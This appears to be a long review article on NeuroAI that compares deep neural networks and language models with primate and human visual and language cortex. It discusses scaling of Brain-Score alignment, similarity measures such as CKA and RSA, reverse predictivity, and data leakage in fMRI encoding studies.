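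Gokce and Schrimpf's controlled training runs also showed that the choice of training images matters. They trained most networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, or on EcoSet, whose 565 categories reflect the objects people commonly encounter. They estimated that with unlimited data, the score would reach at most 0.46 for ImageNet and 0.48 for EcoSet, where 1 is the noise ceiling. Networks trained on photographs of places fell below the trend, and training on handwritten digits barely helped.

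These differences have two possible explanations. A network trained on varied photographs of objects may learn what a primate learns from the world. Those photographs also resemble the test images, so the network will have features suited to the test images whether or not it works like a brain. Testing networks on images unlike those in their training sets would help to distinguish these explanations.

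### Does language help?

CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match photographs with captions, predicts human visual cortex well, and so do some language models that have never processed an image. This led some researchers to suggest that language shapes human visual representations. In *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2024), Conwell and colleagues repeated the comparison in a species without language. They recorded responses to the same 1,000 photographs in four people and six macaques, then gave the photographs to vision networks and only captions to language models. The language models predicted high-level visual cortex in both species, and scores varied across the models in much the same way.

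The monkeys cannot have acquired this from language. Captions and IT probably preserve some of the same distinctions among scenes because captions mention the objects in a photograph and IT responds to those objects. This is good evidence that representations can overlap without a shared task, as the universal-convergence view predicts. It also supports the weak-evidence view, because a language model processing the words "a dog on a beach" is not doing what a monkey's visual system does with the pixels.

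*Visual Categorization* (Wang, 2026) reports that monkeys generalize many visual rules, such as animate versus inanimate, but fail on culturally defined ones. In this respect they are closer to networks trained only on images than to humans. The neural scores do not reveal this behavioral difference. A language model's activations also contain the cultural categories, but a regression that predicts IT responses from those activations can give those categories zero weight. They would lower the model's score only if the comparison were reversed, predicting the model's units from neurons.

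### How alignment changes with scale

Until about 2020, it was reasonable to hope that engineers would produce better models of the brain just by building more accurate networks. Gokce and Schrimpf tested this by separately varying the number of weights in a network and the number of training images. They trained standard designs of several sizes, widened or deepened some of them, and used subsets of the data with as few as one image per category.

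Brain-Score tests a network on V4 and IT by using a linear regression to predict the responses of 88 V4 and 168 IT recording sites from the network's activations. The regression is fitted on 90% of 2,560 images and tested on the rest. For V1 and V2, Brain-Score uses 315 texture images and about 100 neurons in each area. The behavioral score uses 240 images to measure whether the network confuses the same objects as primates do. Brain-Score divides each score by its noise ceiling.

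Two curves summarize the results:

$$S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16} \qquad\quad S_{\text{behavior}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

$S$ is the alignment score, and $C$ is the training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations) divided by $10^{13}$. The first number in each formula is the limit that the score approaches as compute grows. The second number sets how far below that limit a small network starts, and the exponent sets how fast the gap closes.

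For a network trained with $10^{16}$ operations, $C$ is 1,000. Since $1{,}000^{-0.16}$ is about 0.33, the predicted neural score is 0.48 − 0.55 × 0.33, or 0.30. With a thousand times as much compute, $C$ is a million, $C^{-0.16}$ falls to 0.11, and the score rises to 0.42. Another thousandfold increase would add only 0.04.

| Training operations | Neural alignment | Behavioral alignment |
|---|---|---|
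| $10^{16}$ | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| $10^{19}$ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| $10^{22}$ | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Gokce and Schrimpf caution that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they trained, which matters most for the last row. The behavioral curve has no ceiling below 1, but it rises so slowly that reaching 0.9 would take about $10^{32}$ operations by this formula, more than ten trillion times the compute in the second row.

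Adding training images improved alignment more than adding weights. According to the fitted curves, the best alignment for a given amount of compute $C$ comes from increasing the number of images in proportion to $C^{0.7}$ and the number of weights in proportion to $C^{0.3}$. With ten times the compute, that means about five times as many images and twice as many weights. Scale improved alignment most in IT, less in V4, and least in V1 and V2. Neural alignment still plateaued when the networks were trained without labels.

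Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, extended the analysis to eight datasets to check that the plateau wasn't a quirk of a few old monkey recordings. The datasets covered electrode recordings from macaques and fMRI, EEG and MEG from people. Alignment plateaued in all eight, though at different levels. Large public networks that were not used to fit the curves, including CLIP and the self-supervised DINOv2 and DINOv3, also followed them. Architecture mattered a good deal for networks with little training, but much less for networks with a lot. At large scale, vision transformers could overtake CORnet-S.

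The largest gains came from fitting the regression on more pairs of images and brain responses, which leaves the network unchanged. Gokce and colleagues found that scores rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of pairs doubled. The extrapolated limit was a perfect score of 1 for one fMRI dataset and all three EEG and MEG datasets, above 0.9 for a large macaque dataset, and about 0.8 for the largest fMRI dataset. Fine-tuning the networks on brain recordings usually added no more than 0.01 to 0.02.

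Part of the shortfall at the 0.48 plateau comes from the regression, which has too few brain responses to find the right weights, so the plateau does not mean that networks lack half of what the visual cortex represents. More data could improve the predictions. But it is hard to judge how closely a network resembles the brain when the same network can look much more or much less brain-like depending on how long the subjects spent in the scanner.

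### Do better classifiers become worse models?

Linsley, Feng and Serre report that networks' IT scores on Brain-Score rose with ImageNet accuracy until it reached about 70%, where the best networks explained about half of the neural variance. Among more accurate networks, the best IT scores fell rather than levelling off.

They found a similar reversal with recordings in which monkeys had looked at different parts of natural photographs. Of the hundreds of networks they tested, 111 recognized objects about as accurately as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019. Among the less accurate networks, IT scores increased with accuracy and with the amount of training data. Among the more accurate ones, neither size, training data nor architecture explained the differences in IT scores.

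The recordings came from an earlier study, *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023), which had tested 135 networks. The data are limited because each of the two monkeys saw only 14 photographs and the electrodes were in patches of IT that respond strongly to faces. One of the study's own examples also looks more like a plateau than a decline, since a network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons as well as one with 84.9%.

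A plateau could come from the regression or the recordings, which are the same for every network. But if more accurate networks score lower under the same procedure, their features must have become less useful for predicting IT. The two groups also sampled networks differently. Linsley, Feng and Serre traced the best scores at each level of accuracy among networks that many teams had built with different training recipes. Gokce and Schrimpf trained their own networks and averaged scores over four visual areas. In the 2026 extension, the scores of the most accurate networks clustered near the top and did not fall. The evidence for a plateau is therefore strong, but the decline may be specific to IT, to certain recordings or to the choice of networks.

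The strong correlation between accuracy and IT predictivity that Yamins and colleagues reported in 2014 no longer holds for the most accurate networks. Linsley, Feng and Serre attribute this to a change in which parts of an image networks rely on. They used an online game called ClickMe to map the regions that people consider important for recognizing an object, then compared these maps with the regions that most affected each network's decision. Beyond a certain accuracy, the maps diverged. Some networks relied on backgrounds or even watermarks.

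This is consistent with the improvement in behavioral alignment that Gokce and Schrimpf found. They measured which objects a network confuses, and a network can make the same mistakes as a person while using different parts of the image. To correct the problem, the 2023 study also trained six networks to classify ImageNet with a penalty whenever the regions that influenced the network differed from those people had marked. These networks predicted IT significantly better than any others in both monkeys. Self-supervision and training for robustness to small image changes had made no difference. This is the most helpful result on scale for the shared-task view, since it suggests that networks fail to match IT partly because ImageNet rewards shortcuts that primates do not use.

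### Texture or form

*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) takes up Bowers and colleagues' suspicion about texture and gives a different account of the match. It observes that better object recognition does not reliably improve neural predictions. It attributes the match to texture-like representations that networks share with the human visual system, rather than to global form, the overall arrangement of an object's parts.

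Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, had tested the same idea with EEG. Fifty-seven people viewed 200 photographs and two altered versions of each, one with the background removed and one that kept only local texture, so that no object was recognizable. Each image appeared for a tenth of a second at a time. Loke and colleagues then ran the images through five networks, including a vision transformer, and used the dissimilarities between each network's responses to different images to predict those in the EEG.

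When people viewed the original photographs, a network's responses to those photographs predicted the EEG only marginally better than its responses to texture versions of them, which contained nothing a person could name. The predictions were most accurate when people viewed the textures themselves. Loke and colleagues concluded that networks predict the EEG largely because both are sensitive to texture.

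EEG may exaggerate the role of texture. It blurs together the activity of large areas, and *Human visual cortex and deep convolutional neural network care deeply* found that networks predict EEG signals mainly through object backgrounds and less through object categories. *Scene segmentation processes drive EEG-DCNN alignment* reports that earlier layers predict EEG better than the deeper layers specialized for categories. A signal dominated by scene layout and background is poorly suited to studying object form. The method that produced the textures also used an image network, which could have favored the kinds of pattern that networks detect.

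Recordings from single neurons avoid the blurring. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports that macaque IT is also biased toward texture, based on recordings made while the shape, texture and pose of objects were varied independently. If so, networks and IT share a sensitivity to texture, and their match isn't only due to shapes and textures occurring together, as cat shapes do with cat fur. But people rely on shape to recognize objects, so this shared sensitivity would not explain recognition, and whatever reads out the activity of IT would have to give more weight to shape.

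### Which views gain

Evidence from the ventral stream partly supports the shared-task view. Networks trained on natural images match the ventral stream much better than networks with random weights do. But the strong form of the view, that better classifiers are better models of the brain, fails at high accuracy. Its defenders can still argue that ImageNet is the wrong task, and can cite the experiment with networks trained on human importance maps.

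The small effects of architecture and objective fit the universal-convergence view better. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions, or patterns of variation, in neural networks and found that some recur across architectures and tasks. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) found that, among 162 vision models, those with more of the widely shared dimensions predicted macaque IT better. None of architecture, objective, training data, size or performance explained why the shared dimensions emerged. The shared dimensions were easier to interpret than the others and depended more on what an image depicts. This is hard to reconcile with the view that texture alone produces the match, though texture and category are often correlated in photographs.

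The strongest support for the weak-evidence view comes from how these studies compute their scores. Reweighting a network's features can affect the score more than training the network does, and models that read captions predict brain responses in monkeys. The instrument view is consistent with both findings. For a laboratory that wants to predict visual cortex responses in 2026, Gokce and colleagues' results suggest funding more brain recordings before paying for a larger network.

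## Whether a higher similarity score means a more brain-like network

Every similarity measure ignores some differences between a network and a brain, so the network that scores as most brain-like on one measure can rank lower on another. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams cites a review that documented well over 30 measures. Some test how well one system's activity predicts the other's, and others test whether the two systems' responses form the same shape.

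### What each measure ignores

Let $X$ be the table of a network's activations and $Y$ the table of a brain area's responses, each with one row per image and columns that have a mean of zero. A regression that predicts $Y$ from $X$ gives the same score after any reversible linear mixing of the network's units, because the fitted weights can undo the mixing. With a ridge penalty, this is only approximately true. The score also depends on the direction of the regression, since $X$ may predict $Y$ well even when $Y$ predicts $X$ badly.

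Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the two tables equally. It finds the weighted sum of units and the weighted sum of neurons that correlate most strongly, then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is usually the average of these correlations, and reversible linear mixing of either table doesn't change it. As a result, CCA gives large networks high scores too easily. With 4,000 units and only 1,000 images, some weighted sum of the units can reproduce almost any list of 1,000 responses, even random numbers, so researchers have to compress the activations first.

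Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is stricter. In its linear form,

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit and every neuron, and the denominator scales the result so that identical tables score 1. Rotating either table, which means describing the same activity along a different set of axes, leaves CKA unchanged. So does multiplying the whole table by one number. Stretching the activity in one direction more than in others does change the score.

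The Procrustes distance measures how far apart the two tables remain after the best possible rotation:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F=\sqrt{2-2\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*}$$

Here $Q$ can be any rotation or reflection, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Researchers first rescale each table so that its squared entries sum to 1, and if one table is narrower, they add columns of zeros to it. The distance is unaffected by the same changes as CKA, but it also satisfies the triangle inequality, so two systems that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other. Williams values this property because it lets researchers place many networks and brain areas on one map and look for clusters.

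Researchers routinely treat RSA and CKA as separate tools, although Williams points out that they are equivalent once RSA includes a centering step. Let $K=XX^{\top}$ be the table of dot products between the network's responses to each pair of images. The squared distance between its responses to images $i$ and $j$ is

$$D_{ij}=K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}.$$

The first term is constant along each row and the second along each column. Subtracting each row's mean and each column's mean, then adding back the overall mean, removes both terms and leaves $-2K_{ij}$. The centered distances therefore contain the same information as the dot products. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two systems' tables of dot products, so RSA gives the same number as CKA if it centers the squared distances and compares them by cosine.

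The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Suppose, for example, that a brain area carries two unrelated signals, $a$ and $b$, at equal strength. One network carries both, but $a$ is three times as strong as $b$. A second network carries both at equal strength, along with an unrelated signal $c$ that the brain area lacks.

| Measure | Network with $a$ stretched | Network with extra signal $c$ |
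|---|---|---|
| Regression, network to brain | 1 | 1 |
| Regression, brain to network | 1 | 0.67 |
| CCA | 1 | 1 |
| CKA | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Procrustes, as $1-d^2/2$ | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The usual regression and CCA give the same score to the network with the extra signal and the network with the stretched signal. The network with the extra signal scores higher on CKA, because squaring the covariances makes the stretched signal dominate in the other network. The stretched network scores higher on Procrustes. Which network is more like the brain depends on whether the relative strength of signals matters more than the presence of additional ones, which no formula can determine.

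Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, cite two 2024 studies, by Soni and colleagues and by Ahlert and colleagues, in which the rankings of real networks were also inconsistent under different measures. Studies using different measures have also reached different conclusions about training. Using regression, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that a single objective, predicting how the world changes, gave high scores throughout the visual cortex. Using RSA, Sartzetaki and colleagues (2024) found that video models did best in early visual areas, while training on the meaning of images mattered most in later ones. The measure may not be the only reason for this difference, since these were separate studies.

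### Brain-Score and the Algonauts challenge

Brain-Score, the public ranking from Schrimpf and colleagues, combines several tests into one number. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2019) calculated the overall score as the plain average of the V4, IT, behavior and timing scores.

For V4 and IT, Kubilius and colleagues took the median correlation between predicted and recorded firing from 70 to 170 milliseconds after an image appeared. For behavior, they compared each network's pattern of successes and failures with that of 1,472 people, so a network that never made a mistake could not get a perfect score. They also estimated when each object could first be decoded from activity in monkey IT as reliably as the monkeys identified it, and checked whether the network took longer on the images that took IT longer.

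With four equally weighted parts, a gain of 0.2 in one part raises the total score by 0.05, and a loss of 0.2 in another cancels that gain. Two networks with the same total can therefore resemble the brain in different ways. For most networks, Brain-Score also used whichever layer best predicted each brain area. A network with hundreds of layers is more likely to have one that predicts well, which is one reason some researchers now correct scores for a network's width and depth. CORnet-S, the recurrent network that Kubilius and colleagues built, instead had one designated part for each of the four areas of the ventral stream, and it ranked first at the time.

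The platform has since added tests for V1, V2 and the brain's language areas. In March 2026 its maintainers accepted a test of how well neurons predict network units, which addresses a weakness of the original neural scores.

The Algonauts challenge is a series of contests in which entrants predict withheld brain responses. It began with still images in 2019, and later rounds used videos and then films with sound and speech. Entrants can train on the released brain recordings and combine several networks, as the 2025 winner, TRIBE, did. A winning entry shows how much of the response can be predicted from the stimulus, which is the goal under the instrument view, but it need not resemble the brain in how it is built or in what it learned to do.

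### Networks that tie

Höfling and colleagues tested 47 networks on fMRI from ten people who each watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. The networks included image classifiers, video models, CLIP, and a network trained to work out three-dimensional layout from several views. Another 26 had the same architecture and were trained on the same indoor scenes, but for different tasks. For each visual area, Höfling and colleagues chose each network's best layer using 1,000 of the videos and scored it on another 102, with both regression and RSA.

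A network counted as tied with the best one if its average score fell within the middle 95% of recalculated averages for the best network. Each recalculation used ten people drawn at random from the original ten, with repeats allowed. Most brain areas had several tied networks. V-JEPA 2, a video model trained without labels, had the highest overall score on both measures, but CLIP and the three-dimensional network were also among the best. These networks differ in their training data, objective and architecture.

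With only ten viewers, a wide range of scores counts as a tie, and a larger group might separate some of these networks. Höfling and colleagues also averaged each network's activations over the whole clip, which would hide differences in how the networks respond over time. But many published rankings have similar limits, so a small lead on a leaderboard is poor evidence that one network is more brain-like than another.

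Networks with the same score may predict different parts of the brain's response. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used fMRI data from eight people who had viewed the same 515 photographs several times. They looked for patterns across voxels that they could predict reliably from one set of repetitions to another, and weighted each pattern by how reproducible it was. In areas V1 to V4, three patterns carried 89% of the total weight on average. In some cases, a trained network and a randomly initialized one predicted the responses about equally well but recovered different patterns. Because a few patterns carry most of the weight, a network can get a fairly good average score while missing much of the rest.

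### Using another brain as the standard

A noise ceiling shows how well a perfect model could predict one brain, but no two brains are identical. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025), Feather, Khosla and colleagues proposed comparing the gap between a network and a brain with the gap between two brains. A network passes their test if its behavior and internal representations differ from one individual's by no more than another individual's do. The test is named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine's conversation can be told apart from a person's.

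The choice of measure affects whether a network matches one person's brain as well as another person's brain does. In the video study, Höfling and colleagues set this benchmark by predicting one viewer's responses from another viewer's brain. The best networks matched or beat the benchmark in almost every area when compared by regression, but showed no similar sign of reaching it with RSA.

A network can predict a person's brain activity better than another person's scan can, partly because scans contain noise and the network's activations do not. Averaging the scans of nine viewers before predicting the tenth viewer's removes much of the noise and sets a substantially higher standard, which Höfling and colleagues suggest may be a more meaningful target. Predicting better than a single noisy scan is weak evidence that a network could take the place of a brain.

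Höfling and colleagues therefore added a further requirement, which they call alignment pattern analysis. They measured how well one person's activity in a region such as V1 matched another person's activity in V1, V2, V3 and every other visual region. The resulting list of scores is the region's alignment pattern. The patterns were consistent across people and differed between regions. For six regions, including V1, V2 and V3, the patterns also resembled the wiring between regions more closely than expected by chance. This wiring was estimated from brain scans of 1,065 other people.

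A network layer that resembles V1 should match V1 best and match the other regions to the same relative degree as a human V1 does. No network matched this human pattern as closely as people match one another. The V-JEPA models, which ranked highest by similarity score alone, matched the pattern poorly for most regions. Under regression, they predicted V1 and higher areas about equally well. If a weighted sum of a layer's features can recover the complex features of higher areas, the layer is useful for predicting V1 but is unlikely to be a good model of it. For most regions, far fewer candidates remained when networks had to tie for best on both the similarity score and the pattern across regions.

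This requirement still compares networks with the best network available, so a network that meets it is not necessarily brain-like. It also relies on fMRI, in which neighboring regions can look alike for reasons unrelated to computation. It is mainly useful for identifying networks that score well in every region because they contain many kinds of features.

Qian, Geisler and Wei, in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, also compared networks with a second brain, but only on the information needed to tell objects apart. For each pair of categories, such as cars and chairs, they found the direction in each system's activity that best separates the two. An image's position along that direction shows how clearly the system identifies it as a car. They then correlated the two systems' positions across the images within each category. A high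 correlation means that the same cars are hard for both systems to distinguish from chairs.

The neural representations of two monkeys, recorded at 100 sites in each animal's V4 and IT, had a correlation of 0.57. The average correlation between the monkeys and 43 image classifiers was 0.29, although the classifiers agreed with one another about as well as the monkeys did. Classifiers that were more accurate on ImageNet matched the monkeys less, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and similarity. This adds to the evidence from Linsley and colleagues that better classifiers have become worse models of IT. Training networks to resist tiny changes to an image made them more like one another but no more like the monkeys.

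The 0.57 comes from a single pair of monkeys. Qian and colleagues also took every network's activations from the layer just before the output, which may suit some designs better than others. Choosing the best layer for each network could narrow the gap. Even so, the high agreement among the classifiers suggests that networks can converge on a solution that differs from the brain's.

### Which mapping to allow

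Researchers who compare two brains still have to decide how flexible the mapping between them should be. Matching individual units one to one is strict, a weighted sum is more flexible, and a deep network is more flexible still. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose finding the strictest set of mappings that still predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible, then using the same set to map between animals and networks in both directions.

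Thobani and colleagues first compared copies of a single network that had started from different random weights. A weighted sum predicted the middle layers of one copy from another only moderately well because of the activation function, the nonlinear step at the end of each unit's calculation. Before this step, the copies were related almost linearly. The step disrupted the relationship, and the next layer's sums restored it, an effect they named "zippering". They designed a mapping that undoes the activation function, applies a weighted sum and then applies the function again. This mapping predicted the copies nearly as well as a seven-layer network fitted to a million images.

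A similar mapping also outperformed ordinary regression on recordings from 31 mice, which suggests that the way neurons turn input into firing affects how activity in one brain relates to activity in another. In human fMRI, ordinary ridge regression did as well as any other method, perhaps because each voxel averages over too many neurons for the effect to show.

Many researchers had assumed that strict mappings predict less but are better at telling brain areas apart. Thobani and colleagues tested this with a silhouette score:

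$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Here $a$ is the average dissimilarity between an area and the same area in other animals, and $b$ is its average dissimilarity to other areas. If a mapping gives $a=0.2$ and $b=0.6$, the score is 0.67. A very strict mapping might give $a=0.8$ and $b=0.9$, for a score of 0.11, because it makes even the same area look dissimilar across animals. One-to-one matching had this problem in the networks, the mice and the people. Regression or the zippering mapping was better at both predicting responses and distinguishing areas.

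This is the best answer so far to the objection that regression is too flexible to be informative. When Thobani and colleagues predicted human fMRI from several networks, the scores barely differed, but when they predicted the networks from the fMRI, the scores spread out. The highest score went to a topographic network, which arranges its units on a sheet and favors similar responses from neighbors, as in the cortex. It had also best reproduced the layout of the visual cortex, so two kinds of evidence support it.

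### When the images create the similarity

Even a carefully chosen measure can give a misleading score on some sets of images. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with two simple systems that represent animals and vehicles by two features. In one system, the similarity of two objects depends on the straight-line distance between their features. In the other, it depends only on the angle between them, measured from the origin. Two objects at (1, 1) and (3, 3) are about 2.8 apart but lie in the same direction from the origin, so the first system treats them as different and the second treats them as identical.

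For a set of birds and bicycles, distances and angles happened to rise and fall together, and RSA gave the two systems a high score. Dujmović and colleagues call this a mimic effect. For dogs and airplanes, distances and angles did not vary together, and the same two systems, unchanged, scored low. They call the score's dependence on the chosen images a modulation effect.

Dujmović and colleagues argue that mimicry is likely in practice because commonly used image sets have nested categories, such as faces within animate things. Two systems can reflect this nesting while relying on different features of the images. Testing on held-out images from the same set does not rule out mimicry, since the same features still occur together.

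Encoding models have a related weakness with unfamiliar types of image. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* tested whether regressions fitted to network activations could predict neurons' responses to such images. Predictions were worse for artificially generated images than for everyday ones, and networks that recognized objects well in unusual pictures did not reliably predict neurons' responses to those pictures any better. A network's success in predicting responses to ordinary photographs may therefore depend on regularities in those photographs.

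More demanding images can reveal differences between networks that ordinary tests miss. Some researchers build controversial stimuli, on which networks make conflicting predictions. Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading networks that had seemed tied differed when researchers used them to design images for controlling neurons.

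### Predicting the network from the brain

The usual regression does not penalize a network for signals that the brain lacks, so Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar reversed its direction in *Reverse Predictivity* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, March 2026). They used the responses of neurons in macaque IT to predict the responses of each unit in a network. A network's reverse predictivity is the average share of its units' variance that the neurons could explain.

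The images, described in York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), were 1,320 pictures of ten objects, such as a bear, a chair and a plane, against natural backgrounds, and 300 more that showed the same objects as outlines, drawings or other artistic variations. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), an earlier report on the project, reports 288 recording sites across two macaques. The monkeys had to choose which of two objects they had seen, for all 45 pairs of the ten objects, and 80 people provided behavioral data for comparison.

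Networks explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses, but the neurons could not predict many of the networks' units. The pattern held for AlexNet, ResNet, Inception and a vision transformer. When Muzellec and Kar predicted each monkey's neurons from the other's, the results were similar in both directions.

The units that the neurons predicted well ("common" units) were better at predicting which images people and monkeys found difficult than the units that the neurons predicted poorly ("unique" units). The unique units thus still support object recognition, but in a way that matches primate behavior less closely.

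The index that Muzellec and Kar use to combine the two directions is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{BPI}=\frac{2\,R_{\text{fwd}}\,R_{\text{rev}}}{R_{\text{fwd}}+R_{\text{rev}}}$$

Forward predictivity, $R_{\text{fwd}}$, is the share of variance in the neurons that the network explains, and reverse predictivity, $R_{\text{rev}}$, is the share of variance in the network's units that the neurons explain. Suppose a brain carries signals $a$ and $b$, and a network has one unit each for $a$, $b$ and $c$. The network predicts both brain signals perfectly, so forward predictivity is 1. The brain predicts $a$ and $b$ perfectly and $c$ not at all, so reverse predictivity is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 2/3. The harmonic mean of the two scores is 0.8. When the scores are far apart, the harmonic mean is much lower than the ordinary average. For example, a forward score of 1 and a reverse score of 0.1 have an average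 of 0.55 but a harmonic mean of 0.18.

A reverse score that low is realistic. *Add ReversePredictivity (muzellec2026) benchmark* (2026), code that the user S4b1n3 submitted to Brain-Score, gives AlexNet about 0.10. The benchmark predicts noise-free activations from noisy neural responses, so its noise ceiling of 0.88, unlike the usual one, comes from the consistency of the predictors.

One objection is that 288 sites are a tiny sample of IT, so a unit that looks unique to the network may have a counterpart among the millions of unrecorded neurons. The sites can span at most 288 independent dimensions. If IT's activity had more dimensions than that, the recorded neurons would fail to predict parts of even a perfect copy of IT. Thobani and colleagues, who favor comparing in both directions, say they still have to investigate this sampling problem.

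The monkey-to-monkey control answers part of the objection. Two similar samples of neurons should predict each other about equally well even if both miss a lot, so symmetry alone is expected. But the small sample limits how well a monkey's neurons predict both another monkey's neurons and a network's units. If they predict the other monkey's neurons better, as York University's account implies, the network must differ from a second monkey in some way. That difference could still be harmless, because a network layer may mix signals that the brain keeps in separate areas, and recordings from IT alone would miss the signals in other areas.

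Reverse predictivity can also rise for reasons other than greater likeness to the brain. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) trained a network without labels while controlling how its activity was spread over dimensions. If the variance along the $i$-th largest dimension is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, a larger $\alpha$ concentrates the activity in fewer dimensions. Increasing $\alpha$ raised reverse predictivity from 12% to 29%, and the harmonic mean from about 20% to 31%.

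By the formula, the rounded figures from Kostousov and colleagues imply that forward predictivity fell from at least 44% of the variance to about a third, a drop they describe as modest. A network with fewer independent signals is easier to predict from any set of neurons, so some of the gain may have come from simplifying the network. The topographic network may have benefited in the same way, because making neighboring units alike leaves fewer independent signals. Scores in both directions are more informative when researchers report them separately, along with the number of dimensions in the network's activity.

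Muzellec and Kar draw somewhat different conclusions from their result. Kar says that if the brain cannot predict the models, they "don't really serve as good hypotheses for the brain". Muzellec's abstract for a talk, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, still calls networks the strongest mechanistic hypotheses available. The data fit both positions, because a model can be wrong in many respects and still be better than its rivals. Slides from EPFL (2025), the Swiss university where Schrimpf now works, make the case for networks on this basis, listing some as the best current predictors of both brain function and human behavior.

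The reverse test helps show defenders of the shared-task view what to change in the networks. According to Muzellec's abstract, larger capacity and training on a single task improved forward predictivity but lowered reverse predictivity. This fits the defenders' reply that newer networks are too large and that labeling photographs is the wrong task. Ziaee and colleagues (2025) trained networks on several objectives that matter for behavior, and predictivity could improve in both directions.

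## Language models as predictors of brain activity

Models that read only captions can predict activity in visual cortex because captions name what a photograph shows. Researchers can also give a language model the same story that a person reads or hears, and test whether the two process the words similarly. The brain recordings have to come from people, mostly using fMRI and sometimes using electrodes on the cortex of patients. Most studies focus on the language network, a group of frontal and temporal regions, mainly in the left hemisphere, that respond strongly to sentences and only weakly to meaningless words.

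### From words to a predicted signal

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. This list, called a static embedding, is the same wherever the token occurs, so "bank" starts with the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about money. In each layer of a transformer, a step called attention mixes in information from other tokens, so the activations for "bank" depend on the context. GPT-2 XL, which many of these studies use, has 48 layers with 1,600 activations per token. It processes text from left to right and was trained to predict the next token. BERT processes the whole sentence at once and was trained to fill in hidden words.

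An fMRI scanner takes an image about every two seconds, during which a narrator speaks several words. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) uses a common method to align the words with the images, in data from seven people listening to radio stories. It interpolates the language model's activations for the words to the times of the images, then enters them into a regression at four delays of about two to eight seconds. For the image taken 20 seconds into a story, the predictors describe the words spoken at about 18, 16, 14 and 12 seconds. With GPT-2 XL, each voxel's regression would have 4 × 1,600 = 6,400 predictors. The study fitted the weights on nine stories and predicted the responses to a tenth.

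Other researchers assume a standard shape for the blood response instead of estimating it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tried both methods in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* and found similar patterns across the brain. When people read one sentence at a time, researchers often have a single response per sentence, so they reduce the tokens to one list of numbers by adding them up, averaging them or keeping only the last. Electrode recordings avoid the blood delay, so researchers can fit a separate regression for each moment before and after a word begins and see when a layer predicts best.

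### The early results

In *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)*, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) used brain recordings from people reading a story to study four language models, including BERT. They compared layers and varied how much preceding text the models received. They found that one change to BERT improved both its predictions of brain activity and its performance on tests of grammar.

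Two years later, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on three datasets. In the first, ten people read short passages one sentence at a time in an fMRI scanner. In the second, five patients with electrodes read 52 sentences word by word. In the third, five people listened to eight stories during fMRI. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the main findings. GPT-2 XL accounted for 100% of the explainable variance in the passage dataset. Models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting brain activity, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as evidence that the brain predicts words too. Even transformers with random weights predicted brain activity surprisingly well.

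In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, Caucheteux and King (2022) analyzed existing fMRI and MEG recordings of 102 people's responses to 400 unrelated sentences. How closely a model matched the brain depended mainly on how well it could predict words from their context. Later in training, however, a model could keep getting better at predicting the next word without its predictions of brain activity improving too.

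### How neighboring samples leak

The 100% figure depended on how Schrimpf and colleagues divided the data. They assigned samples to the training and test sets at random, so a test sentence usually had neighbors from its own passage in the training set. Brain responses to neighboring sentences are alike partly for reasons unrelated to the words, such as the slowness of the blood response and gradual changes in the reader's alertness.

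Suppose a voxel ignores language completely, but each of its samples correlates at $\varphi=0.5$ with the next one and at $\varphi^2=0.25$ with the one after that. If a test sample $y_t$ has both neighbors in the training set, the best linear guess is

$$\hat{y}_t=\frac{\varphi}{1+\varphi^2}\,(y_{t-1}+y_{t+1})=0.4\,(y_{t-1}+y_{t+1}).$$

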